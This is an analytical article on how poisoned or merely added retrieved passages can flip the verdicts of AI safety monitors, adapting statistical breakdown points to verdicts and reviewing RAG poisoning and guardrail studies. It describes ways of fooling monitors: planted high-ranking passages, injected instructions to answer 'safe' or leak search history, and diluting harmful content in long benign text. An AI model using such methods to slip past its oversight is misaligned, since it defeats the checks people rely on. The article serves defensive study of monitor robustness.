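# Breakdown points for AI monitors that read poisoned retrieved context

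## What a breakdown point is, and what it means for a verdict

An AI monitor is a system that gives a verdict on content or behaviour, such as whether a message is safe, whether a claim is true, or which of two answers is better. Some monitors use only the material they are asked to judge. Others first search a collection of documents and read the results, because fresh or specialised documents can make the verdict more accurate. Anyone who can get a document into that collection has a way to influence the monitor.

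In robust statistics, the study of estimates computed from partly bad data, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push it arbitrarily far from the value it would have on clean data. This definition works for means and medians, but it has to change for a verdict, because a verdict can only flip.

### Retrieval and the monitors that use it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages and a language model then reads them. The model's built-in knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, and retrieval supplies what is missing when the model is used. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that joins an instruction, a question and the k highest-ranked passages into one long text for the model to read. The number k is usually small. Most of the paper's experiments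 use k = 10 and k' = 1, where k' is the number of passages an attacker controls.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the raw sources through indexing, search and prompt assembly to the answer and its delivery. Its central observation is that an attacker doesn't have to touch the model or the prompt the user sees. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 describe attacks at the earliest point, on the collection, before any search takes place.

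Several kinds of monitor fit this description. A safety classifier, or guardrail, reads a conversation and labels it. The prompt in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) is typical. The model receives a list of unsafe categories and a conversation, and must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. A fact-checker retrieves evidence for or against a claim and then rules on it. A judge grades or ranks other models' answers, sometimes with reference documents available. Some detectors look up labelled past cases and classify a new case by how closely it resembles them.

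### Poisoning and prompt injection

Poisoning means planting false or misleading passages where the search step will find them. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives an example. A fact-checker is given the true claim that Amazon asked the public for donations to pay sick leave to contractors and seasonal workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The planted passage says official company statements confirm the opposite, so a fact-checker that retrieves it has evidence against the claim. To succeed, a planted passage must both rank high enough for the search step to fetch it and mislead the model that reads it.

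Prompt injection is text in the material under review that the model obeys as an instruction instead of weighing as evidence. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a passage with instructions to ignore earlier instructions and send the user's search history to an outside address. The equivalent attack on a monitor would be a passage with an instruction to answer "safe".

False passages and injected instructions overlap, since a planted passage can carry an instruction, but they affect a monitor differently. A false passage is one of the k retrieved passages, and the others can outweigh it. An instruction need not make any factual claim, and if the model follows it, the number of honest passages retrieved with it no longer matters.

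### The breakdown point of an estimate

The statistician Frank Hampel coined the term "breakdown point" in a 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). The thesis analyzed how an estimate responds to a very small amount of bad data. Hampel recalled in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that this analysis needed a second number to show how far from the clean model it stays useful, and that the simplest candidate was the point at which the estimate grows without bound.

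Hampel's definition was asymptotic, which means that it describes samples growing without limit. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a finite-sample version in 1983, in "The Notion of Breakdown Point", and that is the one to use for a monitor with ten passages in front of it. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, restate it. With the letters adapted, the breakdown point of an estimator T at a sample x of n values is

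$$\mathrm{BP}(T,x)=\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{m:\ \sup_{y}\,|T(y)-T(x)|=\infty\Big\}$$

where y runs over every sample that one can make from x by replacing at most m values with anything at all. In words: count upwards from one corrupted value, stop at the first number that lets the attacker move the estimate without limit, and divide by n.

Corrupting a single value can move the mean by any amount. Raising one of n values by c raises the mean by c/n, and c can be arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which is 9% for eleven values and 0.1% for a thousand.

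The median can withstand many more corrupted values. With eleven values, it is the sixth in order of size. If an attacker replaces five of them with enormous numbers, the six remaining originals are all smaller, so the median is still an original value and stays within the range of the clean data. If the attacker replaces a sixth, only five originals remain and the median becomes one of the attacker's values. In general, the number of replacements needed to break the median of n values is (n+1)/2, rounded down. The breakdown point is therefore 6/11 for eleven values, 5/10 for ten, and close to one half for any large sample. The geometric median, which extends the idea to points in many dimensions, breaks after the same number of replacements.

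No reasonable estimator of location has a breakdown point above one half. "Reasonable" here means equivariant, so adding c to every value in the sample raises the estimate by c. Suppose we make sample A by adding a huge c to half the values in a clean sample of even size. Subtracting c from every value in A gives sample B, where the shifted half is back at its original values and the other half is lower by c. A and B each differ from the clean sample in only half their values, but by equivariance their estimates differ by exactly c. Both estimates cannot stay near the clean estimate as c grows, so corrupting half the data is always enough to break the estimator. Davies and Gather prove a general form of this argument.

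They also show that the breakdown point can depend on the sample as well as on the method. Their example is the median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median distance of the values from their own median. For eleven distinct values, its breakdown point is 5/11. But if five of the eleven values are identical, changing one more to match them makes six identical, and the measured spread falls to zero, so the breakdown point at that sample is 1/11. This dependence on the sample hardly arises for location estimates such as the median, but it is the main consideration for verdicts.

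### Why a verdict needs another definition

The formula above gives a plainly wrong answer for an average of monitor scores, which commonly lie between 0 and 1. Corruption cannot make an average of such scores infinite, so under the formula the average never breaks down, however many passages the attacker writes.

*Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) takes an arbitrary estimator and caps its output at n and −n. The capped estimator can never become infinite, so it counts as perfectly robust under the literal definition, although nothing useful about it has improved. The paper recommends remembering the spirit of the definition, which is that the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contamination that could make an estimator or a test totally uninformative.

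One way to adapt the breakdown point to a bounded scale is to ask when an attacker can drive the estimate to the edge of its range. Hampel's original wording allowed for this, with correlations in mind, which lie between −1 and 1. But under this definition, an attacker must replace all ten of ten positive scores to bring their average down to 0, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 1. Hampel reports being suspicious whenever someone claims a breakdown point of 1, and the suspicion is justified here because the mean is the most fragile estimator in the textbook.

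The person relying on a monitor wants to know when the verdict changes, and the verdict changes when the score crosses a threshold. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, supply the matching definition. They fix a distance η and ask for the smallest share of replaced observations that can move the estimate by at least η:

$$\mathrm{BP}_{\eta}(T,x)=\frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{m:\ |T(y)-T(x)|\ge \eta\ \text{for some } y \text{ with at most } m \text{ values replaced}\Big\}$$

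Letting η go to infinity recovers the definition of Donoho and Huber. Ke and Avella Medina then treat a statistical test as a function that outputs 0 or 1, and define its breakdown point as the smallest share of observations that must be replaced to change its output. They credit this decision-level idea to a 1996 paper by Zhang. The equivalent for a monitor is the flip point, the smallest share of corrupted passages that can change a particular verdict.

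For example, a fact-checker might score each of ten passages for how well it supports a claim, and accept the claim if the average is at least 0.5. The scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.62. If an attacker sets one of the 0.9 scores to zero, the average falls to 0.53 and the fact-checker still accepts the claim. If the attacker sets both to zero, the average falls to 0.44 and the fact-checker no longer accepts it. The flip point is therefore 2 of the 10 passages, or 20%.

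We can reach the same answer by asking how far m corrupted observations can move the estimate, which Ke and Avella Medina call the m-sensitivity. Here one corrupted passage can lower the average by at most 0.09, and two can lower it by at most 0.18. The clean average is 0.12 above the threshold, so it takes two to change the verdict. In general, changing one of k scores between 0 and 1 moves their average by at most 1/k. With ten passages, a verdict that clears its threshold by 0.12 is therefore always safe against one corrupted passage.

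Using the median would not have helped here, even though its breakdown point at ten values is 50%, against 10% for the mean. The median of the ten scores above is 0.65. Zeroing one of the top scores lowers it to 0.55, and zeroing two lowers it to 0.45, so the verdict flips after two replacements, just as it does with the mean. If all ten passages scored 0.6, two replacements would still flip the verdict under the mean, which would fall to 0.48, but it would take five under the median. The median resists replacement better than the mean when the honest passages agree with one another, but it loses much of that advantage when their scores are spread across the threshold.

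Ke and Avella Medina find the corresponding pattern in simulations. They drew samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations from normal distributions with true means between −2 and 2, kept the samples in which a test rejected the hypothesis that the mean is zero, and computed what share of contaminated observations would reverse that decision. The share was smallest for true means near zero and grew as the mean moved away in either direction, so stronger signals were harder to overturn. The same rule applies with ten passages instead of a thousand observations, but the share changes in steps of ten percentage points, one step per passage.

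An attacker can also force a wrong verdict in two directions, and one may be harder than the other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test suite for the safety of RAG systems, includes Google's ShieldGemma among its classifiers. ShieldGemma scores a response against four policies, and the response counts as unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. An attacker can therefore cause a false alarm by inflating one score, but hiding a real violation requires lowering every score above 0.5, which is harder when there are several. Ylvisaker's *Test Resistance* (1977) made this distinction for statistical tests, giving each test one number for its resistance to acceptance and another for its resistance to rejection. For a monitor, resistance to missed violations usually matters most, and a single quoted flip point may leave it unclear which direction is meant.

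Some well-established tests are easy to force toward one verdict. The Goldfeld–Quandt test, for example, checks whether the noise in a regression has constant spread, and a single observation can force it to reject constant spread, according to *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026). The paper offers a more resistant test but warns that outliers concentrated in one place distort that test's results well before there are enough of them to force a decision.

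### Counting votes

Voting is the simplest way to combine separate readings. Suppose a monitor reads eleven passages one at a time, each reading yields "true" or "false", and the majority decides. Without an attack, the vote is 8 to 3 for "true". If an attacker rewrites two of the eight "true" passages to yield "false", the vote is 6 to 5 and the verdict is still "true". Rewriting three makes it 5 to 6 and changes the verdict to "false", so the attacker needs to rewrite only 27% of the passages, well under half.

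If the attacker can only add passages and the honest ones all stay, the attacker needs six votes instead of three. Five added votes for "false" produce a tie at 8 to 8, and a sixth reverses the verdict. The attacker then holds six of the seventeen votes, or 35%. Replacing a vote closes the gap by two, because it takes one from the leading side and gives one to the other, while adding a vote closes it by one. With a clean lead of d votes, a strict reversal therefore takes either ⌊d/2⌋ + 1 replacements or d + 1 additions.

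| Clean vote | Replacements needed | Share of 11 | Additions needed | Share of new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 1 | 9% | 2 | 15% |
| 7 to 4 | 2 | 18% | 4 | 27% |
| 8 to 3 | 3 | 27% | 6 | 35% |
| 9 to 2 | 4 | 36% | 8 | 42% |
| 10 to 1 | 5 | 45% | 10 | 48% |
| 11 to 0 | 6 | 55% | 12 | 52% |

A majority verdict is safe against any corruption below one half only if the honest passages all agree. Defences that rest on voting often assume an "honest majority", meaning that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are corrupt, but this assumption alone does not guarantee that the verdict holds. If honest sources split 6 to 5 on a contested question, rewriting one passage on the majority side reverses the verdict.

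Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, finds that an estimator's breakdown points under replacing values and under adding them are equivalent for practical purposes and have the same limit in large samples. The median of N values breaks down after (N+1)/2 replacements, rounded down, or N additions, and either way about half of the final sample is contaminated. Serfling lightheartedly excuses anyone who has compared one estimator's replacement breakdown point with another's addition breakdown point.

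For flip points, the difference between replacing votes and adding them does not disappear as the number of votes grows. If the 8 to 3 vote is scaled up to 8,000 to 3,000, the attacker must replace 22.7% of the votes or add enough to make up 31.3% of the new total. The gap closes only as the clean vote approaches unanimity. A reported share of hostile material is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether that material replaced clean items or was added to them. In *GPE* (2026), a fact-verification benchmark with an adjustable "poison ratio", poisoned documents may do either. Three poisoned documents make up 30% of the evidence if they replace three of ten clean ones, but 23% if they are added to all ten.

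Retrieval itself falls between the two. The number of slots is fixed, so each planted passage that gets in pushes out an honest one, as in replacement, but the attacker does not choose which. In the injection setting of Xiang and colleagues, the honest passages keep their relative order, so the lowest-ranked ones drop off the end. Xiang and colleagues distinguish this from modification, where the attacker rewrites particular honest passages and can aim at the most damaging ones. In the 8 to 3 vote, the verdict flips once planted passages have replaced three of the eight "true" passages. If the lowest-ranked passages all say "true", three injections suffice. If the three "false" passages are at the bottom, the first three injections only swap one "false" for another, and the attacker needs six. The flip point for the same clean vote therefore ranges from 27% to 55%, depending on how the search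 step ranked the honest passages.

Some systems take a vote among monitors rather than among passages. *RAG-Safety-Bench* runs three safety classifiers on each response, Meta's Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, and labels the response unsafe when at least two of them flag it. One changed vote reverses a 2 to 1 decision, and two reverse a unanimous one. These counts assume that each act of corruption affects only one monitor. If three monitors read the same retrieved passages, one hostile passage may sway all three, and the panel offers much less protection than its size suggests.

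### Why reading everything in one prompt gives no guarantee

An ordinary RAG system puts all k passages into a single prompt, and the model produces one answer. None of the counts above applies to such a system, because it takes no vote.

In a vote over separate readings, one corrupted passage changes one vote. In an average of ten scores between 0 and 1, it moves the result by at most 0.1. A language model that reads ten passages together has no such built-in limit, because its answer depends on the whole joined text. A passage can add its own claim and also change how the model treats the other nine, and an injected instruction is the extreme case. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, one bad passage among six determines the answer.

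Proving that a verdict survives one corrupted passage requires showing that no text an attacker might put there could change it. This is easy for a vote, because any text yields only one vote. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for joint reading. Xiang and colleagues therefore give ordinary RAG no certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases proved to stay correct whatever an attacker writes in at most k' passages. Its guarantee covers only the clean run, with zero corrupted passages. Their own system, RobustRAG, gets a certificate by reading the passages in separate groups and combining the answers.

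A monitor that reads its retrieved passages jointly does not always fail at the first hostile one. A capable model may still reach the right verdict despite several false documents when the genuine evidence is strong, and experiments can measure how often it does. But these experiments cover only the attacks that somebody tried, and Xiang and colleagues point to a long record in AI security of stronger attacks, designed against a particular defence, that overturned earlier claims of robustness. A measured flip point for such a monitor is therefore an upper estimate, and the only lower bound anyone can prove is a single passage.

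### Three shares that are easy to confuse

A statement such as "the attacker controlled 1% of the documents" can refer to three different totals.

The largest pool in which to measure an attacker's share is the whole collection. That share is often tiny, but this is weak evidence of safety because attackers write their passages to rank highly in retrieval. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* cites work by Zhong and colleagues from 2023 in which 50 adversarial passages were enough for an attack success rate above 94%. In a collection of a million passages, 50 would be 0.005%.

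The next measure is poison occupancy, k'/k, the share of the k retrieved passages that are poisoned. A breakdown argument about passages depends on this share because the monitor never reads the rest of the collection.

Even that can mislead, because not every retrieved passage bears on the question. Xiang and colleagues sort passages into honest and useful, honest but irrelevant, and malicious. They think a robust answer is achievable only when the useful honest passages outnumber the malicious ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a human could not answer accurately from the passages alone.

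Suppose an attacker plants five passages in a collection of a million, and the search step returns ten passages, three of them planted. Only two of the seven honest passages address the claim. The attacker then controls 0.0005% of the collection, 30% of the retrieved passages and 60% of the retrieved passages that address the claim. The honest-majority assumption holds, because seven of the ten retrieved passages are honest, but the attacker still wins three to two if the vote counts only passages that address the claim.

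The result then depends largely on how the monitor treats a passage that contains no evidence. If irrelevant passages count as abstentions, the attacker wins this vote three to two. If they count as votes for a default verdict, the five noisy passages can outvote the three planted ones. But they also outvote the two useful honest ones, so a default of "safe" would hide a real warning even with no attacker present. A designer has to settle this rule before applying the one-half limit to the system, and has to count how many planted passages the search step returns before using a figure for the collection to draw conclusions about the verdict.

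## Safety classifiers that change their verdict when given harmless documents

Safety classifiers often change their verdicts even when none of the passages has been poisoned, although the idea of a flip point assumes that they won't. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) put unaltered Wikipedia passages next to the material that five classifiers were judging, and roughly one verdict in ten changed. The study, which has also appeared as *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, is the source of the classifier prompt described earlier.

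### Measuring flips with no attacker

Three of the five classifiers are versions 2, 3 and 4 of Meta's Llama Guard. The other two are GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, general-purpose OpenAI models that She et al. turned into classifiers by giving them the same prompt. The tests used 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. For each query, BM25, a keyword-based search method, fetched the five best matches from 27.9 million Wikipedia passages.

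An input guardrail classifies the user's query before any model answers it. Here each guardrail classified the query twice, once alone and once with the five passages attached.

Output guardrails judge a model's response, so eight language models first answered the queries with the passages in context, producing 54,179 responses. Each guardrail then judged every response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. The response was the same both times, so any change in verdict had to come from the passages.

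The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ. For an input guardrail g, a query x and the same query with passages attached, x_RAG, it is

$$\mathrm{FR}=\frac{|\{x:\ g(x)\neq g(x_{\mathrm{RAG}})\}|}{|\text{dataset}|}$$

The flip rate can be computed without labeled data, so it is practical for tens of thousands of responses. But it measures consistency, so a guardrail that answered "safe" to everything would have a perfect flip rate of zero. A flip can also correct a mistake, so the rate is much more informative when split into bad flips, from right to wrong, and good flips, from wrong to right.

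### Most of the flips were for the worse

Input verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% for the most stable model to 24% for Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard. Every query was harmful, and 72% of the flips changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to an incorrect "safe" one.

The share of harmful queries that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points on average. That rise equals the bad flips (from caught to missed) minus the good ones (from missed to caught). Combined with the average flip rate, it implies about nine bad flips and two good ones per hundred harmful queries. Bad flips are a larger share of that total than the 72% average, presumably because the 72% is an average over models and the models that flipped most also had the highest share of bad flips.

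These misses matter more in a RAG system than elsewhere because retrieval can make the answering model more dangerous as well as making the guardrail less reliable. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Llama-3.1-8B gave accurate answers to 6% of harmful questions without documents, and to 41% when one of the documents contained the answer.

Output verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases, with a range of 5% to 15%. The models' stability ranking was almost completely different from their ranking as input guardrails. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable input guardrail but the least stable output guardrail, while Llama Guard 4 went from the worst of its family to the best. A model's flip rate in one role is therefore a poor guide to its flip rate in the other.

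The responses had no safety labels, so She and colleagues inspected 150 output flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail. They judged that 96 (64%) were changes for the worse. The count was 24 of 30 for Llama Guard 4 but only 10 of 30 for Llama Guard 3, so in that sample the documents corrected Llama Guard 3 more often than they misled it. If the 64% share is applied to the average flip rate, about five verdicts per hundred got worse and three got better.

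### The pull towards "safe"

She et al. repeated the experiment on 1,569 safe queries from two benchmarks that test for excessive refusal. Input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but only 33% of those flips made a correct verdict wrong. Around seven in ten flips changed the verdict to "safe", for both harmful and safe queries. The harmless documents therefore reduced false alarms on safe queries but made the classifiers miss violations in harmful ones.

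She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a more complicated input makes the verdict uncertain. The shift toward "safe" is much weaker for output guardrails. Of 200 hand-labelled output flips, covering responses to both harmful and safe queries, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

It adds to many guardrails' existing tendency to miss violations rather than raise false alarms. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in *POLY-GUARD*, which tested 19 guardrails without retrieved documents. Llama Guard 4 caught 60% of the violations in material from online communities and 29% of those in code generation.

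One passage is enough to cause most of the flips. As an output guardrail, GPT-oss-20B had a flip rate of 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. The other models' rates rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points as passages were added. Among the five input guardrails, Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of passages, while the flip rates of three others hardly changed.

Irrelevant passages can also flip a guardrail's verdict. When She et al. replaced the search results with five random Wikipedia passages, the flip rates of four output guardrails fell by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. The rate fell for three input guardrails and rose for two. Switching from BM25 to Contriever, which matches passages by meaning, lowered most of the rates, but many verdicts still flipped.

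### Newer guardrails and longer documents

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a larger test of the same weakness. They embedded short safe or unsafe samples in neutral Wikipedia text, varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words, and tested 15 guardrail configurations. The share of unsafe samples caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs.

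| Guardrail | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% | 78% | 70% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 23% |

Five of the Wikipedia passages in the earlier study total at least about 800 words, so the 1,000-word column is the closest comparison. Some newer guardrails lose little performance at that length. The right-hand columns apply to monitors that read whole reports or long agent transcripts, and there even the most robust model in the table misses almost a third of the unsafe samples.

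The average for safe samples fell by only 1.3 points, but 11 of the 15 configurations showed the same shift towards "safe", becoming more likely to pass safe samples as the text grew. Chen and colleagues attribute the declines in the other four to output that didn't follow the required format, which they counted as a wrong verdict.

The researchers also tested whether length alone caused the drop in detection. When they filled the space with copies of the unsafe sample, detection fell from 85% to 68% over the full range of lengths, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with neutral filler. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, because the unsafe sample had become a small share of the text. Measurements inside six of the models are consistent with this explanation. Attention to the unsafe sample at the moment of decision fell by a factor of three to five. When the researchers masked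 everything except that sample, detection on long inputs rose from 48% to 70%.

Dilution may also explain why the first passage has most of the effect. A 15-word query makes up all of the text when it stands alone, 8% when one 165-word passage is added, and 1% when ten such passages are added, so most of the drop in the query's share comes from the first passage.

The two studies differ on whether random or related text does more harm. Chen and colleagues found that random filler lowered detection about 2 to 4 points more than filler on the same topic did, and they suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to risk. In the earlier study, most of the output guardrails were more stable with random text.

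### More reasoning and a warning in the prompt

She et al. tried two general remedies, and neither helped much. Setting GPT-oss-120B to high reasoning effort lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 points on outputs. They couldn't report a result for GPT-oss-20B because it used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

The other remedy was to revise the prompt to include a warning that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and an instruction to ignore them. All five output guardrails and three of the five input guardrails then flipped less often. But for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the flips were bad, which can cancel the gain. For example, if flips fall from ten per hundred to nine while the bad share rises from 70% to 80%, bad flips rise from 7.0 to 7.2 per hundred.

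Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting long inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words, running the guardrail on each, and calling the whole input unsafe if the guardrail flagged any chunk. With a rule for choosing the chunk size, this raised the average F1 score of six guardrails at 32,000 words from 40 to 79. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) The method is related to isolate-then-aggregate, but it needs only one flagged chunk instead of a vote. Added passages can't override a flagged chunk, so they are a poor way to hide a violation, but a single planted passage that looks unsafe is enough to cause a false alarm.

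### The baseline that a flip point needs

Suppose a guardrail catches all of 100 harmful queries when it sees them alone. It misses 9 when five clean passages are added, and 14 when an attacker replaces one of the five. A researcher who compares the 14 misses only with the bare-query result will attribute all 14 flips to the attacker, although 9 of them may have happened without one. Those 9 have a flip point of zero hostile passages when measured from the bare query.

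A test of poisoned passages therefore needs three verdicts on every item: one without documents, one with k clean passages, and one after k' of those passages have been replaced with poisoned ones. The attacker's effect is the difference between the second and third verdicts. Subtracting one overall flip rate from another only approximates this effect, because a poisoned passage can also undo a flip that the clean passages caused.

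The clean passages should match the planted ones in length and position. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails caught more unsafe prompts when the unsafe text was at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle. The gap was 7 points at 250 words and 31 points at 16,000. A planted passage that is longer than the one it replaces, or that moves the query to a worse position, could change the verdict for reasons unrelated to its content.

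The baseline also measures security, because an attacker can add harmless text deliberately. The six guardrails that Chen and colleagues studied most closely caught, on average, 65% of a set of harmful requests buried in long, benign, machine-written text. A filter that looks for false claims or injected instructions would have nothing to flag in the benign text.

### When the monitor can do without the documents

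She and her colleagues argue that a general-purpose safety verdict should depend on the harm in the query or the response, regardless of which documents were retrieved. If that is right, the simplest fix is to withhold the documents from the monitor. An input guardrail can judge the query before retrieval, and an output guardrail can judge the response using only the query as context. The documents then can't change an input guardrail's verdict, and a poisoned passage can affect an output guardrail's verdict only through its effect on the response.

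Amazon Bedrock already lets developers tag the parts of a prompt that its guardrails should evaluate. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives RAG as an example, where checking only the user's query may be enough because the search results come from trusted sources. But if the collection is poisoned and nothing inspects the search results, an injected instruction in them reaches the answering model unchecked.

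Withholding the passages also loses the verdict changes that corrected errors. On the safe queries, the passages removed roughly five more false alarms per hundred than they added. This is a weak reason to keep them, since an operator who wants fewer false alarms can often raise the threshold for "unsafe" directly, without making leniency depend on the search results.

Some monitors can't work without the documents. A grounding check tests whether a source supports an answer, and the version described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* requires both the source and the query. Long sources are also a problem for these checks. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guardrail that compares a new input with stored examples, using Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. On short inputs, the part that reads the model's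 internal state scored 0.99 at separating supported from unsupported answers, where 0.5 is chance. Above 1,000 tokens it scored 0.56, and stored examples of matching length raised the score only to 0.61. A second component read just the first 256 tokens, so on every long input it cut off the question and the answer being checked. The short stored examples all came from one of the benchmark's six source datasets, so a change of subject may account for part of the decline.

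Monitors of AI agents can also need context, because the same action may be safe in one situation and harmful in another. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that logs a problem and waits for a human when it should stop a process immediately. A judge that saw the action and the current situation caught all 24 such traps and blocked none of the correct actions. The paper treats this result as an upper bound because the judge had the same information as the agent. An attacker who could write part of that information would also be attacking the judge.

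A detector of injected instructions has to read the documents because they contain the instructions. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example of "Delete all previous output", which is harmless in a disk-utility manual and hostile in a retrieved news item. Rai trained a small model to read the query and the documents together and tested it on 120 pairs, each placing the same sentence in a harmless and a hostile setting. The model labelled both halves correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 27% for Llama Guard 3, which saw only the documents. When Rai hid the documents, the detector caught no attacks. It also caught almost none of the planted passages in PoisonedRAG, an outside benchmark whose passages state fluent falsehoods and contain no instructions.

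## Models that read true and false passages together

True passages alone change about one guardrail verdict in ten. False passages change far more, and several research teams have measured how the damage grows as a model reads more of them alongside true ones. In most of these tests, a single false passage does much of the damage, and nothing special happens when half the passages are false. By contrast, a majority vote over passages that otherwise agreed would not change until about half of them were false.

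### PoisonedRAG and the studies that followed

The standard version of the attack comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, February 2024). It assumes an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer, and who can add a few passages to the collection but cannot read the rest of it or query the model. The attack succeeds if the system's reply contains the chosen answer.

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million passages, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The five passages for each question were only about 0.0002% of the collection. But the model read only the top five search results, and about 96% of those were planted, so it had almost no genuine evidence to use and a majority vote would also have failed.

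The test with longer result lists is more informative about mixed evidence. When the system retrieved 50 passages, only about 10% of them were planted, yet the attack still succeeded on 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, another question set. Another test used fact verification, where the model must decide whether the retrieved texts support a claim, refute it or don't settle it. The model gave the attacker's chosen verdict on 97 of 100 claims, again with five passages planted and five retrieved.

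In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini reading five passages. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of questions from the original question set, compared with the 97% first reported. Zhang and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the change of model, since the original, PaLM 2, was no longer available. On yes-or-no questions, the attack succeeded 65% of the time.

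When more passages containing correct answers were added to each collection, the attack success rate on the yes-or-no questions fell from 65% to 35% with a medium-sized addition and to 11% with a large one. Part of the drop occurred because correct passages pushed planted ones out of the top five search results. The rest presumably occurred because the model had more good evidence to read. In the original collection, most questions had only one correct passage in the top five even without an attack, and retrieving more passages brought in mostly irrelevant text. Most attacks there worked about equally well however many passages the system retrieved.

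Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had already tested these two kinds of honest passage separately. When they kept one false passage in the prompt and added more and more ordinary search results, the models' scores barely improved. Adding passages written to state the correct answer helped considerably, especially when there were several false passages. An irrelevant passage lowers the share of false passages but gives the model no reason to doubt them. Su and colleagues suggest that when a model reads only a few passages, the number of false ones matters more than their share.

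*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test on building regulations. Increasing the number of planted passages from one to five raised their share of the references cited in an answer from about 22% to 42%. The attack became more successful even though the number of clean references also doubled, from about 3.5 to 7.

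### One, two or three altered passages

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the damage one passage at a time. The system retrieved three passages, mostly evidence from a fact-verification dataset, and gave them to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Fasolino then used simple rules to alter some of the passages, swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. Fasolino compared each answer with the model's answer from the same passages unaltered, which is the clean-passage baseline needed to identify a flip point.

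| Passages altered | Runs | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating the false content | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 of 3 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The "lost" column covers only the runs where the unaltered passages had led to a correct answer. The last two columns cover all runs.

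The first altered passage accounts for half of the total loss. But the study has only 37 distinct questions, and the 95% intervals are wide, at 25% to 48% for one altered passage and 52% to 92% for three. A steady rise to 72% would give 24% for one altered passage and 48% for two, so these data can't rule out a steady rise. We would also expect a steady rise if only one of the three passages contained the answer, because altering one at random would hit that passage a third of the time. Altering a passage also removes any true evidence it contained, which adding a false passage does not.

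The more general lesson is to group runs by the number of passages actually altered, not the number of alterations requested. A rule can alter a passage only if it finds something to change, and many of the passages contained no suitable number. When Fasolino requested alterations to all three passages, the number rule changed all three in only 6% of cases, and the negation rule changed all three in 37%. In the 418 runs in the top row, Fasolino requested an alteration and the rule made none. Grouping those runs by the number requested would have made the model look more robust than it was.

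An earlier version of the study had the opposite fault, because its rounding formula always altered at least one passage, even in the published "clean" baseline. Fasolino replaced those results and withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of alteration.

Counting the actual alterations doesn't ensure that the four rows cover equally difficult questions, because passages full of names and numbers may belong to different questions from passages with nothing to swap. Differences in difficulty could account for some of the slope.

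### Agents that rule claims true or false

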